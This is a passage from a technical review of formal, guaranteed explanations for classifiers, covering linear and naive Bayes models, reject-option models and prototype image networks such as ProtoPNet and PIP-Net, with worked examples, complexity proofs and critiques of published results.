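| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Does not like station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.49 |

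The product is 0.001444 for young and 0.000115 for older, so the model predicts young. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and the difference between the two sums is the margin. Each answer then adds its own amount to the margin, the logarithm of its probability if young minus the logarithm of its probability if older. This makes the model linear. (Where a probability is zero and has no logarithm, Marques-Silva and colleagues use a large negative number instead.)

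The observed margin of young over older is 2.56. The effect of freeing an answer is how far this margin falls when the answer changes to the worst possible one for young. For station 1, the worst answer is "does not like", which lowers the margin by 6.43. Freeing station 3 does not lower the margin, because the observed answer, "likes", is already the worst one for young.

With all four answers free, the worst-case margin is 2.56 − 14.82 = −12.26. Fixing the answers for stations 1 and 2 raises it by 6.43 + 5.90 = 12.33, just enough to make it positive. The explanation is therefore that the listener likes station 1 and does not like station 2.

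Marques-Silva and colleagues round the logarithms before subtracting them, and the result is close enough for rounding to matter, but the original probabilities confirm the answer. In the worst case, the listener likes stations 3 and 4, and the products are 0.000361 for young and 0.000344 for older. The model still predicts young, but with a probability of 51%, compared with 93% for the observed answers.

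### Finding a smallest explanation by sorting

The same calculation works for any two-class linear model. Let M be the observed margin and δ_j the most that freeing feature j can reduce it. For a numerical feature, δ_j is the absolute weight difference |d_j| times the distance from the observed value to the worse end of the range. A set of facts is an explanation if M minus the sum of δ_j over all the free features is still positive.

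The algorithm has three steps:

- Compute M and all the costs, and subtract every cost from M to get the worst-case margin with nothing fixed.
- Sort the features by cost, largest first.
- Fix features in that order, adding each one's cost back to the worst-case margin, until it is positive.

No explanation can be smaller than the one the algorithm finds. Suppose some explanation uses m features. Replacing them with the m features that recover the most cannot lower the total recovered, so those m features are also an explanation, and the algorithm stops after at most m steps. Sorting n features takes time proportional to n log n, and the other steps take time proportional to n, so the running time is log-linear.

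Sorting is enough for this task because every fact counts equally towards the length of the explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that the task looks like a knapsack problem, in which items have different weights and values. Knapsack problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Facts about numerical features can also be weaker than exact values. If lowering a feature reduces the predicted class's margin, the margin stays positive as long as the feature does not fall below its observed value. The explanation can then use "income of at least 40,000" instead of "income of exactly 40,000".

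The listener's decision has only one explanation without redundant facts, because freeing station 1 or station 2 would allow a drop larger than the whole margin. Other decisions have many such explanations, and Marques-Silva and colleagues extended the algorithm to list them all. The extended algorithm goes through the sorted features, tries both fixing and freeing each one, and abandons any branch that can no longer reach a positive margin. Each set it completes has no redundant facts, because the last feature added is the one in the set that would allow the smallest drop if freed. If the set fails without that feature, it also fails without any other.

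They ran this on naive Bayes models for 37 datasets, with a limit of one million explanations per decision. The 94,174 decisions averaged about 29,000 explanations each, and none took longer than 12 seconds. An earlier exact method, which first converts the whole classifier into a logical diagram, completed that conversion for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 GB of memory.

Computing one explanation took at most a few tens of microseconds. Anchor, a popular method that finds rules by sampling, took 1.55 seconds on average and gives no guarantee. On two datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues checked whether Anchor's rules used the features that appear most often in the exact explanations. Most did, but more than 2,000 rules contained none of them. This is weak evidence against those rules, since a feature can matter without being among the most common.

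### Models that may decline to answer

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends the method to linear models with a reject option. Such a model classifies an input as positive if its score is above an upper threshold, classifies it as negative if the score is below a lower one, and rejects it in between. On a dataset of spam emails, the model rejected 68% of the test cases and was 95% accurate on the rest, compared with 62% accuracy on all cases without the reject option.

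When the model gives an answer, their method, MINABRO, uses the same sorting algorithm with a threshold in place of zero, and stops as soon as the worst-case score reaches the threshold. But under their definition of the classifier, the model declines when the score is exactly at the threshold, so it is safer to stop only once the worst-case score has passed it.

When the model makes no prediction because the score lies between two thresholds, an explanation must keep the score between them. Two quantities therefore matter for each feature, the most it can raise the score and the most it can lower it. A feature with weight 2, range [0, 1] and observed value 0.9 can raise the score by 0.2 but lower it by 1.8. A feature that is important for one threshold may hardly matter for the other, so no single order of features works for both. MINABRO solves an integer program with one yes-or-no variable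 for each feature and one constraint for each threshold.

Fernandes and Rocha tested MINABRO on ten datasets, using logistic regression with all features scaled to [0, 1]. They compared it with AbLinRO, which removes redundant facts by solving a linear program for each feature but does not look for a smallest explanation. The table gives averages for five of the datasets, with MINABRO first and AbLinRO second in each pair.

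| Dataset | Features | Facts when the model answers | Facts when it declines | Milliseconds when it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease | 13 | 7.15 / 7.44 | 6.84 / 6.61 | 1.96 / 974 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.69 / 1.69 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 1.80 / 1,427 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.20 / 30.19 | 44.03 / 48.89 | 5.51 / 3,785 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.33 / 52.44 | 39.33 / 48.80 | 4.96 / 4,572 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 784 | 253.2 / 361.3 | 533.0 / 573.3 | 167 / 64,727 |

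MINABRO was much faster on all ten datasets, even when it had to solve the integer program. For declined cases in Heart Disease, its smallest explanations were longer on average than the other method's, which is odd because a smallest explanation cannot be longer than another valid explanation of the same case. The two methods may have used different numerical tolerances, or there may be an error. The MNIST figures for declined cases appear to come from only three images, based on the reported share of such cases.

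Even the smallest explanations can be too long to read. Two facts explain a typical breast cancer prediction, but a digit needs about a third of its pixels when the model classifies it and two thirds when the model abstains. Anchor's rules are far shorter, averaging 0.16 pixels for the digits the model classified. Many contain no facts, because Anchor accepts any rule it estimates to be right at least 95% of the time. The smallest explanations are longer because they must guarantee the model's output for every possible value of the free pixels.

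### Why several rivals make the problem hard

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate margin over each rival, and hiding a feature can lower each margin by a different amount. Every margin must stay positive. In this example, A is the predicted class and B and C are its rivals.

| | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|
| Observed margin | 7 | 7 |
| Cost of freeing feature 1 | 6 | 0 |
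| Cost of freeing feature 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Cost of freeing feature 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Margin with all three free | −4 | −4 |

Sorting the features by how much each can reduce the margin over B puts feature 1 first, and fixing it is enough to beat B. The same sort for C puts feature 2 first, and fixing it is enough to beat C. Combining the two answers gives a two-fact explanation, but fixing feature 3 alone leaves a margin of 1 over both rivals.

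No fast method is likely to find a smallest explanation every time, because any method that did could also solve set cover, a well-known NP-hard problem. Set cover starts with a list of elements and a list of sets, and asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Any such problem can be turned into a linear classifier:

- Each set becomes a feature with range [0, 1] and observed value 1.
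- Each element becomes a rival. Its weight is −1 on every feature whose set contains the element and 0 on the others, and its bias is 1/2.
- The predicted class has zero weights and zero bias, so its logit is always 0.

The margin over a rival is then the sum of the features whose sets contain that element, minus 1/2. In the worst case, every free feature is 0, so the margin is the number of fixed sets that contain the element, minus 1/2. This is positive exactly when at least one fixed set contains the element. The facts therefore guarantee the prediction exactly when the fixed sets cover every element, so a smallest explanation is a smallest cover.

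This construction needs many rivals, but two are enough if the margin reductions can be arbitrary numbers. Given an even number of positive integers s_j, it is NP-hard to decide whether exactly half of them add up to half the total. Let L be larger than every s_j, and let freeing feature j reduce the margin by s_j against one rival and by L − s_j against the other. A feature that recovers more of the margin against one rival when fixed therefore recovers less against the other. With suitable observed margins, fixing half the features is enough only if their s_j add up to exactly half the total. The same argument applies to MINABRO's two thresholds, so explaining why a model declined to predict is NP-hard too.

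Checking a given set of facts is still fast, since it takes one dominance test. Nearest-neighbour classifiers show the same contrast. Barceló and colleagues prove that, with straight-line distance and a fixed number of neighbours, checking takes polynomial time but finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that even checking a set is hard when as few as two linear models vote on the class.

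MINABRO's integer program extends naturally to several rivals, with one constraint per rival, although Fernandes and Rocha leave the multiclass case to future work. Their timings suggest that such programs can be fast despite their worst-case complexity, but they tested programs with only two constraints.

The other way is to settle for an explanation without redundant facts. Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, describe a method that works whenever checking takes little computation. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping each change that passes the check. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. In the example with B and C, trying feature 3 first leaves features 1 and 2 fixed, while trying feature 1 and then feature 2 leaves only feature 3 fixed.

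## ProtoPNet: proving that a set of prototypes is enough for the prediction

A single pixel means little to a person, so a list of pixels that determines an image classifier's prediction is seldom a useful explanation. ProtoPNet, the image classifier introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), instead compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs and gives the closest matches as its explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the network predicted "royal penguin" because the bird's beak resembles one in a training photograph.

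Such a list can leave out matches that matter to the decision. Soria and colleagues use the dominance test to find out when the list is long enough to guarantee the prediction. The intervals come from the explanation, because each reported match fixes one number and limits others.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

ProtoPNet computes its prediction in four steps:

- A convolutional network, the encoder, turns the photograph into a small grid of vectors, one for each region. These vectors are the patches. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 of them.
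- The network measures the distance between every patch and every prototype, and converts each distance into a similarity.
- For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity over all patches. This number is the prototype's activation.
- A linear head turns the activations into one logit per class.

The features in the dominance test are therefore the activations, one per prototype.

A prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch. From time to time during training, the program moves each prototype onto a patch of a training image, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how enlarging the grid of distances to the size of the photograph gives a heatmap of the match.

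Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, give the similarity between a prototype and a patch at distance d as log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is highest at distance 0 and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Ignoring ε, it is 0.69 at distance 1 and 0.11 at distance 3.

Training usually starts with ten prototypes per class. The head typically gives a prototype a weight near 1 for its own class and a negative weight for the others. In *This Looks Like That*, ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs of 196 car models was within 3% of the corresponding ordinary networks' accuracy.

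### Why one matching beak is not enough

Soria and colleagues use a made-up network to explain the problem. It has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The prototypes' names are only for the reader, since the network stores only vectors.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
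| 3. Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 5. Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts royal.

ProtoPNet explains a decision by reporting the k highest activations, where the designer chooses k in advance. With k = 1, it reports only the royal beak, with an activation of 8. This implies only that every other activation is at most 8. Soria and colleagues point out that the activations (6, 7, 1, 8, 2) fit the same explanation, yet they give emperor a score of 137 and royal 115.

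The dominance test finds the worst case. The margins in this table are calculations from the paper's numbers, with a separate-logit test for comparison.

| Reported prototypes | Range of the others | Royal's smallest lead | Separate-logit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | [0, 8] | −96 | −136 |
| 4 and 2 | [0, 3] | 14 | −1 |
| 4, 2 and 5 | [0, 2] | 56 | 46 |

If only prototype 4 is known, the worst-case vector is (8, 8, 8, 8, 0), where emperor leads by 216 to 120. Adding prototype 2 lowers the upper bound on the remaining activations from 8 to 3. The worst-case vector becomes (3, 3, 3, 8, 0), where royal leads by 95 to 81, so these two prototypes are enough for the prediction.

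The separate-logit test still fails at this point because royal's lowest logit, 80, is below emperor's highest, 81. The test sets prototype 3's activation to 0 when computing royal's logit and to 3 when computing emperor's. It would need a third prototype to pass.

Prototype 2 counts in favour of emperor, but reporting its activation of 3 helps to prove that the bird is a royal penguin, because it puts a ceiling of 3 on the other activations. The exact value isn't needed. If prototype 2's activation could lie anywhere in [0, 3], its worst value would still be 3 and royal's smallest lead would still be 14. The prediction follows from the royal beak's activation of 8 and the limit of 3 on every other activation.

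### What an abductive latent explanation guarantees

An abductive latent explanation (ALE) applies the previous section's idea to hidden features instead of inputs. Its facts imply a condition on the image's hidden representation, and the explanation is correct if the network predicts the same class for every image that meets this condition.

The condition includes everything the chosen method can derive from the facts. In the penguin example, "no other activation is above 3" follows from reporting the two highest activations. A method that derives more from the same facts gives narrower intervals and may need fewer facts.

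Soria and colleagues prove that any explanation that passes the test is correct. Any image that meets the condition has its activations in the box, and because the head is linear, the test covers the whole box. Their definition allows ties, but the pseudo-code of the first algorithm requires a strict lead. The algorithm's explanations are therefore valid under any tie-breaking rule, but some could be longer than the definition requires.

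The proof uses facts about the encoder's output and needs no information about the encoder itself, so the method does not pass intervals through the encoder's layers as IBP does. The calculation therefore takes little compute, even for encoders that are far too large for exact verification.

The guarantee covers every image whose activations meet the condition, but a person cannot tell by looking at an image whether its activations do. A tiny change to the pixels might alter the activations, and a high activation for the royal beak does not prove that a beak is visible. Soria, Chihani and colleagues acknowledge in their October 2025 workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, that their explanations assume the image is properly encoded.

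### Three ways to bound the other activations

The penguin example uses the simplest method, top-k. Each reported activation keeps its observed value, and every other activation can range from 0 to the smallest reported activation. The lower bound is 0 because ProtoPNet's similarity can approach that value but can't go below it.

The other two methods use facts about individual patches, each consisting of a patch, a prototype and the distance between them. Because the positions of the prototypes are known, a patch's distance from one prototype bounds its distance from the others.

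The triangle method applies the triangle inequality. If a patch is at distance r from prototype P, and P is at distance D from prototype S, the patch's distance from S is between |D − r| and D + r. When an explanation reports several prototypes for the same patch, the method takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

The hypersphere method combines the reported distances to bound the others. A patch at distance r from prototype P lies on a sphere of radius r around P. If its distance from prototype Q is also known, it lies on a second sphere, and the two spheres intersect in a smaller sphere. The method finds the smallest ball that contains this intersection and uses the ball's centre and radius to bound the patch's distance to every other prototype. With a third reported prototype, it repeats the step with the ball in place of the first sphere.

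For example, suppose a patch lies at (3, 4) in a plane, and the reported prototypes are P at (0, 0) and Q at (6, 0), each at distance 5 from the patch. The smallest ball then has centre (3, 0) and radius 4. The table gives the bounds for two unreported prototypes.

| Unreported prototype | True distance | Triangle bounds | Hypersphere bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S at (4, 0) | 4.12 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 5 |
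| T at (11, 0) | 8.94 | 6 to 10 | 4 to 12 |

The centre of the ball is at distance 1 from S, so the upper bound is 1 + 4 = 5. The lower bound in the 2025 paper is 1 − 4 = −3, and Soria and colleagues replace such negative values with 0 in their 2026 version. The patch is exactly 4 from the centre, not just within 4 of it, so its distance from S is at least |1 − 4| = 3, which is a better lower bound.

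For T, the triangle method gives tighter lower and upper bounds. Soria and colleagues note that the ball never grows as prototypes are added to the explanation, whereas an extra prototype may not improve the triangle bounds. But a smaller ball does not always give a tighter bound on the distance to a particular prototype. The hypersphere method's upper bound on T's distance from the patch is 10 with Q alone and rises to 12 when P is added. An implementation could avoid this by keeping the tightest bound found so far for each prototype.

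Both methods then convert distances into similarities. Since similarity falls with distance, the largest possible distance gives the lowest similarity. The triangle bounds of 3 to 7 for S become a similarity between 0.02 and 0.11.

An activation is the highest similarity over all patches, so its lower and upper bounds are the highest of the patches' lower and upper bounds, respectively. A patch with no reported distance could match any prototype perfectly, so the smallest possible explanation has one pair for each patch, as Soria and colleagues observe in the follow-up.

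### An error in the printed formula for the centre

Soria and colleagues give the centre of the ball as

C_3 = C_1 + √(r_1² − r_3²) × (C_2 − C_1)/d

where C_1 and C_2 are the centres of the two spheres, d is the distance between them, r_1 is the radius of the first sphere and r_3 is the radius of the new ball. The square root is never negative, so the formula always moves from C_1 towards C_2. The correct centre can lie on the other side of C_1. This happens when the second sphere is so large that r_2² exceeds r_1² + d².

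Suppose the second reported prototype is R at (−5, 0) instead of Q. Its distance from the patch is √80, or 8.94. The correct ball still has its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 4. Starting from P, the printed formula moves 3 units towards R and puts the centre at (−3, 0). The patch is 7.21 from that point, so it lies well outside the ball that should contain it.

Bounds calculated from the misplaced ball can be false. If a prototype were exactly at the patch's position, its true distance would be zero and its true similarity the highest possible, but the bounds would require a distance of at least 3.21 and a similarity of at most 0.09. If that prototype belonged to a rival class, the dominance test could pass even though the prediction was not guaranteed.

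Taking the larger sphere first always puts the centre on the correct side. Starting from R, the formula moves 8 units towards P, to (3, 0). Another remedy is to replace the square root with (d² + r_1² − r_2²)/(2d), which can be negative and works with the spheres in either order. Starting from P in the example, it equals −3, so the move is 3 units in the direction away from R.

The ball in the published proof is correct, but the proof specifies its centre only by the distance from C_1, which leaves two candidates on the line. The same formula appears in the version that Soria and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI 2026. The error could matter because their search adds the closest prototypes first. The ball built so far is then smaller than the sphere being added, and the formula can give the wrong centre if the smaller ball is used as the first sphere. Whether the error affected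 any reported result depends on which of the two the code treats as the first sphere.

### Building an explanation

The top-k algorithm adds the highest remaining activation to the explanation, runs the dominance test, and repeats until the test passes for every rival. In the penguin example, it stops after prototypes 4 and 2.

The result is the shortest explanation of this kind. No unreported activation may exceed a reported one, so the list must contain the image's highest activations. Apart from ties, this leaves one candidate list of each length. Each longer list gives a smaller box, so the first list to pass is the shortest. Other kinds of explanation may still be shorter or simpler, as the ceiling of 3 in the penguin example shows.

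The second algorithm builds explanations from pairs, using either triangle or hypersphere bounds. Its forward pass adds the closest unreported pair, recalculates the bounds and runs the test, repeating these steps until the test passes. A variant spreads the pairs more evenly across the patches. The backward pass then tries removing each pair and puts it back if the test fails.

Like the removal method in the previous section, this search aims for an explanation without redundant facts, which may not be the shortest one. Its number of steps grows with the square of the explanation's length. Neither algorithm needs an external solver, whereas exact explanations in terms of pixels need computationally intensive calls to one.

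The backward pass saves time by trying to remove each pair only once. Soria and colleagues justify this by claiming that a pair needed in a large set is also needed in every smaller set that contains it. This is true if extra facts never loosen a bound, as with the triangle method. It can fail with the hypersphere method, where adding P loosened the upper bound on T's distance. A hypersphere explanation could therefore keep a pair that the algorithm could have removed later, which would make the explanation longer but still valid.

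"Redundant" also has a narrower meaning here than in the paper's definition, which counts an explanation as minimal if, for every smaller set of its facts, some image meets the condition but receives another class. The algorithm checks only that the test fails and doesn't look for such an image.

### Why many prototypes are needed

The usual weights of a ProtoPNet head help explain why top-k lists become long. Suppose each class has ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. When the predicted class is compared with one rival, the contributions from all other classes' prototypes cancel, so the margin is 1.5 times the difference between the total activation of the predicted class's prototypes and that of the rival's.

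Now suppose that five of the predicted class's prototypes have an activation of 4 and the other five have an activation of 1. After the algorithm has reported the first five, a rival with no reported prototypes could still have an activation of 4 on all ten of its own, for a total of 40 against the 20 from the predicted class's reported prototypes. The ceiling must fall below 2 before the predicted class is guaranteed to stay ahead.

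The list must therefore include every prototype with an activation of 2 or more, whatever its class, and at least one below 2. In a network with 200 classes, the list can contain hundreds of prototypes. Most of them belong to classes with no realistic chance of being predicted and are listed only because the algorithm lowers the ceiling one activation at a time.

The same weights would make the separate-logit test almost useless. With 200 classes, 1,980 of the 2,000 prototypes have a weight of −0.5 for both the predicted class and the rival. If each of their activations could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, these prototypes would together lower the calculated margin by 990.

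### Results on seven datasets

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets. CUB200, which has the most classes, contains photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the average length of the explanations for correct predictions, then for incorrect ones. Length is measured in prototypes for top-k explanations and in pairs for the other two kinds. The last column gives the number of possible pairs, calculated assuming ten prototypes per class.

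| Dataset | Accuracy | Top-k | Triangle | Hypersphere | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 36.9 / 61.9 | 6.6 / 19.4 | 8.9 / 28.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 867.6 / 940.8 | 276.7 / 394.3 | 574.4 / 820.2 | 1,000 |
| MNIST | 98% | 8.8 / none | 6.2 / none | 675 / none | 1,600 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 193.6 / 525.5 | 394.8 / 973.5 | timeout | 16,320 |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 67.9 / 122.8 | 748.9 / 18,130 | timeout | 18,130 |
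| Stanford Cars | 90% | 12.3 / 140.6 | 992.1 / 31,633.6 | timeout | 96,040 |
| CUB200 | 84% | 217.0 / 352.0 | 670.9 / 98,000 | timeout | 98,000 |

The hypersphere method exceeded its two-day limit on four datasets. The triangle and hypersphere results come from only five randomly chosen images per class, except on CIFAR-10. The MNIST sample contained no incorrect predictions.

The average top-k explanation has more than ten prototypes on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for these networks are misleading. The averages do not quite show this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average above ten even when many have fewer than ten prototypes. This could be true of correct predictions on Stanford Cars, where the average is 12.3.

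The workshop paper has more direct evidence for one network. On CUB200, Soria and colleagues found that ten prototypes were never enough to guarantee the prediction. Explanations needed 427 prototypes on average, 306 for correct predictions and 673 for incorrect ones. The network was only 68% accurate, and each explanation took about 0.6 seconds to compute.

Incorrect predictions needed longer explanations wherever the comparison was possible. On Oxford Pets and CUB200, the triangle method needed every pair. Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation's length could indicate uncertainty. A simpler cause may be that incorrect predictions tend to have small margins, which leave less room for unknown activations. The margin takes no extra computation, so length would be worth using only if it predicted errors better.

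To compare the methods, Soria and colleagues multiply the length of each top-k list by the number of patches, because each prototype's activation depends on every patch. For correct predictions on CUB200, this turns 217 prototypes into 10,632 prototype-patch pairs, far more than the triangle method's 671. But the top-k list that a person would read has only 217 items. Without the adjustment, the top-k lists are shorter than the triangle method's on all four datasets of larger photographs.

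Several published figures do not fit together:

- For CIFAR-100, the adjusted top-k average over all predictions is 672.9, although the unadjusted figure is 896.6 and there is only one patch. The number 672.9 is also the hypersphere average in the same row, so it is probably a copying error. The AAAI version Soria and colleagues published has the same figure.
- For CIFAR-10, the overall hypersphere average is 20.2. With averages of 8.9 and 28.8 for correct and incorrect predictions, this would require about 57% of predictions to be incorrect, but the network is 83% accurate.
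- For Oxford Flowers, the text reports that incorrect predictions needed every possible pair, or about 16,320, while the table gives 973.5.
- For MNIST, the triangle explanations average 6.2 pairs on a grid of 16 patches. This conflicts with the minimum of one pair per patch in the 2026 paper.

The length of an explanation also depends on numerical accuracy. Soria and colleagues report that existing Python libraries make significant errors when computing distances, so they sometimes widened the bounds to be safe. Wider bounds can make an explanation longer.

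In the 2026 follow-up, Soria and colleagues trained new ProtoPNets on three of the datasets, and the hypersphere method finished on all three. The table shows the average length and computing time over all predictions.

| Dataset | Top-k | Triangle | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 199 in 0.3 s | 5,273 in 60 s | 675 in 12 s |
| Oxford Pets | 99 in 0.1 s | 7,869 in 106 s | 733 in 3 s |
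| CUB200 | 314 in 1.0 s | 1,950 in 214 s | 1,349 in 2,447 s |

The hypersphere explanations were shorter than the triangle ones on all three datasets, whereas in the 2025 experiments they were longer wherever both methods finished. On Oxford Flowers, the average triangle explanation had 5,273 pairs, almost ten times the 547 in 2025. Differences between the trained networks, the sampled images or the code could have contributed, so neither set of results is enough to decide which method is better. The results also varied widely around their averages, and on CUB200 the standard deviation of the hypersphere method's computing time was more than three hours.

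### Do hundreds of matches explain a decision?

In the workshop paper, Soria and colleagues write that it would be "dishonest" to call a list of hundreds of prototypes and activations interpretable, especially for a human reader. They say they care most about explanations that guarantee the decision, even if these are long. In the later paper, they treat the length as a finding about the networks, because it weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design.

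This reply is convincing for the original explanations. A list of ten matches looks complete, and a user cannot tell that the other activations could reverse the decision. The test can at least show when a short list is enough. In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction, but one is not.

The results are weaker evidence that the networks themselves need hundreds of prototypes, because the length of the lists depends on the bounding method as well as on the network. On the new Oxford Flowers network, the triangle method needed almost eight times as many pairs as the hypersphere method. A method with tighter bounds might shorten the lists again for the same network.

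A failed test is also weak evidence about real photographs, because there may be no image with the worst-case activations. When the penguin explanation contains only the royal beak, the worst-case vector is (8, 8, 8, 8, 0). This would mean a bird with a clear emperor beak, a clear royal beak, an emperor's neck patch and no yellow crests. A photograph of a single penguin is unlikely to produce these activations.

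The top-k box contains combinations that no set of patches could produce, because it ignores the positions of the prototypes. A patch that almost coincides with one prototype cannot also be close to another prototype far from the first, and a 2 × 2 grid has only four patches to match with prototypes. The triangle and hypersphere methods use some of this information, but their separate intervals still allow impossible combinations.

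The workshop paper's failed tests do not establish its conclusion that some samples fit the ten-prototype explanations but receive a different predicted class. Even the counterexample in the penguin story is a list of activations, not an image. To prove that an explanation is misleading in practice, a researcher would need to find an image that meets its condition but receives another class. Proving that a shorter list is enough for every image would require working out which combinations of activations the encoder can produce.

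## Prototype networks with cosine, softmax and Gaussian similarity

The triangle and hypersphere bounds for ProtoPNet rely on straight-line distances between patches and prototypes, but several later prototype networks measure similarity differently. In their August 2026 follow-up, Soria and colleagues derive feature intervals for four of them: TesNet, PIP-Net, a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, and ProtoPool. All four end in a linear head, so the dominance test needs only new intervals.

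### TesNet: angles on a sphere

*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces TesNet, whose prototypes are vectors of length 1. Training pushes the prototypes of each class towards right angles with one another. The similarity between a patch and a prototype is their dot product, and the network keeps the highest value over all patches. If the patch also has length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

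Angles also obey the triangle inequality, so the triangle method works with angles in place of distances, up to a limit of 180°. The cosine of each angle bound gives a bound on the similarity.

The hypersphere method also has a counterpart, which replaces the ball with a cap on the surface of the sphere. Suppose a patch has a similarity of 0.6 with each of two prototypes, P and Q, which are at right angles. Each similarity places the patch 53.1° from one prototype, and together they place it 31.9° from the point midway between P and Q. For a third prototype at right angles to both, the triangle method allows similarities from −0.8 to 0.8, while the cap allows only −0.53 to 0.53. No method could narrow the range further, because the squares of the three similarities can add up to at most 1.

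These bounds assume that every patch has length 1. Wang and colleagues give the prototypes length 1 but do not rescale the patches, and their diagram of the network shows an activation above 15, although a cosine cannot exceed 1. The bounds therefore apply to a version of TesNet that also rescales the patches to length 1. An explanation for the original version would need to include each patch's length and multiply the cosine bounds by it.

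### Gaussian prototypes: rescaled distances

A Gaussian prototype has a centre and a spread, σ. The network divides a patch's distance from the centre by σ before converting it into a similarity, so the same distance reduces the similarity less when σ is large.

Soria and colleagues assume that each prototype has the same spread in every direction. They can then reuse the hypersphere method in four steps:

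- Convert each reported similarity back into a rescaled distance.
- Multiply by that prototype's σ to get the ordinary distance.
- Find the ball that contains the patch, as for ProtoPNet, and bound the patch's distance from each unreported prototype.
- Divide each bound by the unreported prototype's σ and convert it into a similarity.

For example, a rescaled distance of 5 from a prototype with σ = 1 and a rescaled distance of 2 from one with σ = 2.5 both correspond to an ordinary distance of 5. If every point in the resulting ball is at most 5 from a third prototype with σ = 2, the patch's rescaled distance from that prototype is at most 2.5. If the spread differed by direction, the spheres would become ellipsoids and this method would no longer work.

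### ProtoPool: the maximum minus the average

A prototype that matches the background may resemble almost every patch of an image. ProtoPool reduces the activation of such prototypes by subtracting the average similarity over all patches from the highest. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), which introduced ProtoPool, calls this focal similarity.

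Soria and colleagues start with an interval for each patch's similarity. Their upper bound on the activation is the highest possible maximum minus the lowest possible average, and their lower bound is the lowest possible maximum minus the highest possible average.

The bounds are sound but can be loose, because the formulas bound the maximum and the average separately even though both come from the same similarities. For two patches with similarities anywhere in [0, 1], the formulas give an activation between −1 and 1. The real range is 0 to 0.5, since the maximum of two numbers minus their average is half the difference between them.

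Exact bounds take little extra work. The upper bound is the largest result from setting one patch to its highest similarity and all the others to their lowest, trying each patch in turn. For the lower bound, let L be the largest of the patches' lower bounds. The bound is L minus the average similarity when each patch's similarity is set to L or its own upper bound, whichever is smaller.

ProtoPool also shares prototypes between classes. In the description given by *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), each class has several slots, and each slot receives a weighted sum of the prototype activations before the final layer. The slot sums and the final layer are both linear, so an implementation can multiply their weights together and run the dominance test directly on the prototypes. Treating the slots as independent features would lose precision, because slots of different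 classes can use the same prototype.

### PIP-Net: shares that add up to one

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of prototype. The encoder gives each patch one number per prototype, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. If one prototype has a share of 0.9 at a patch, all the others together have 0.1. Training encourages each patch to have a share close to 1 for a single prototype.

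For each prototype, the network keeps the largest share over all patches, so every activation is between 0 and 1. The head has no negative weights. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays that also covers PIP-Net, explains that a prototype can therefore only add evidence for a class. Most of the head's weights are zero. In Nauta and colleagues' network for CUB200, 99.3% of them were zero, which leaves about five nonzero weights per class with 768 prototypes.

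The top-k method from the ProtoPNet section works on PIP-Net without changes. Soria and colleagues also introduce a sparse-weight method that uses the zero weights in the head. It first fixes the activation of every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. It then calculates each rival's highest possible score by setting all other activations to 1. If a rival could still win, the method fixes the activation that most lowers the highest of these rival scores.

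In this example, c is the predicted class and k is its only rival.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for c | Weight for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0 | 2 |

Fixing prototypes 1 and 2 gives c a score of 8.6. The rival could still reach 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, so the method next fixes prototype 4, which gives the largest available reduction in the rival's limit, 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. The limit falls to 7.25, below c's score, so the prediction is guaranteed. The explanation contains two prototypes that are present in the image and one that is almost absent.

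The method bounds each class's score separately, which usually loses precision but doesn't here, because every prototype contributes zero to the gap formula from the first section. A fixed prototype's interval has zero width, and a free prototype's weight for c is zero. The separate-logit and dominance tests therefore give the same result.

This result depends on the starting set. If a prototype had weights of 4 for c and 3 for k and could take any value in [0, 1], leaving it free would make the separate-logit test underestimate c's minimum lead over k by 3 points.

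### What a box throws away

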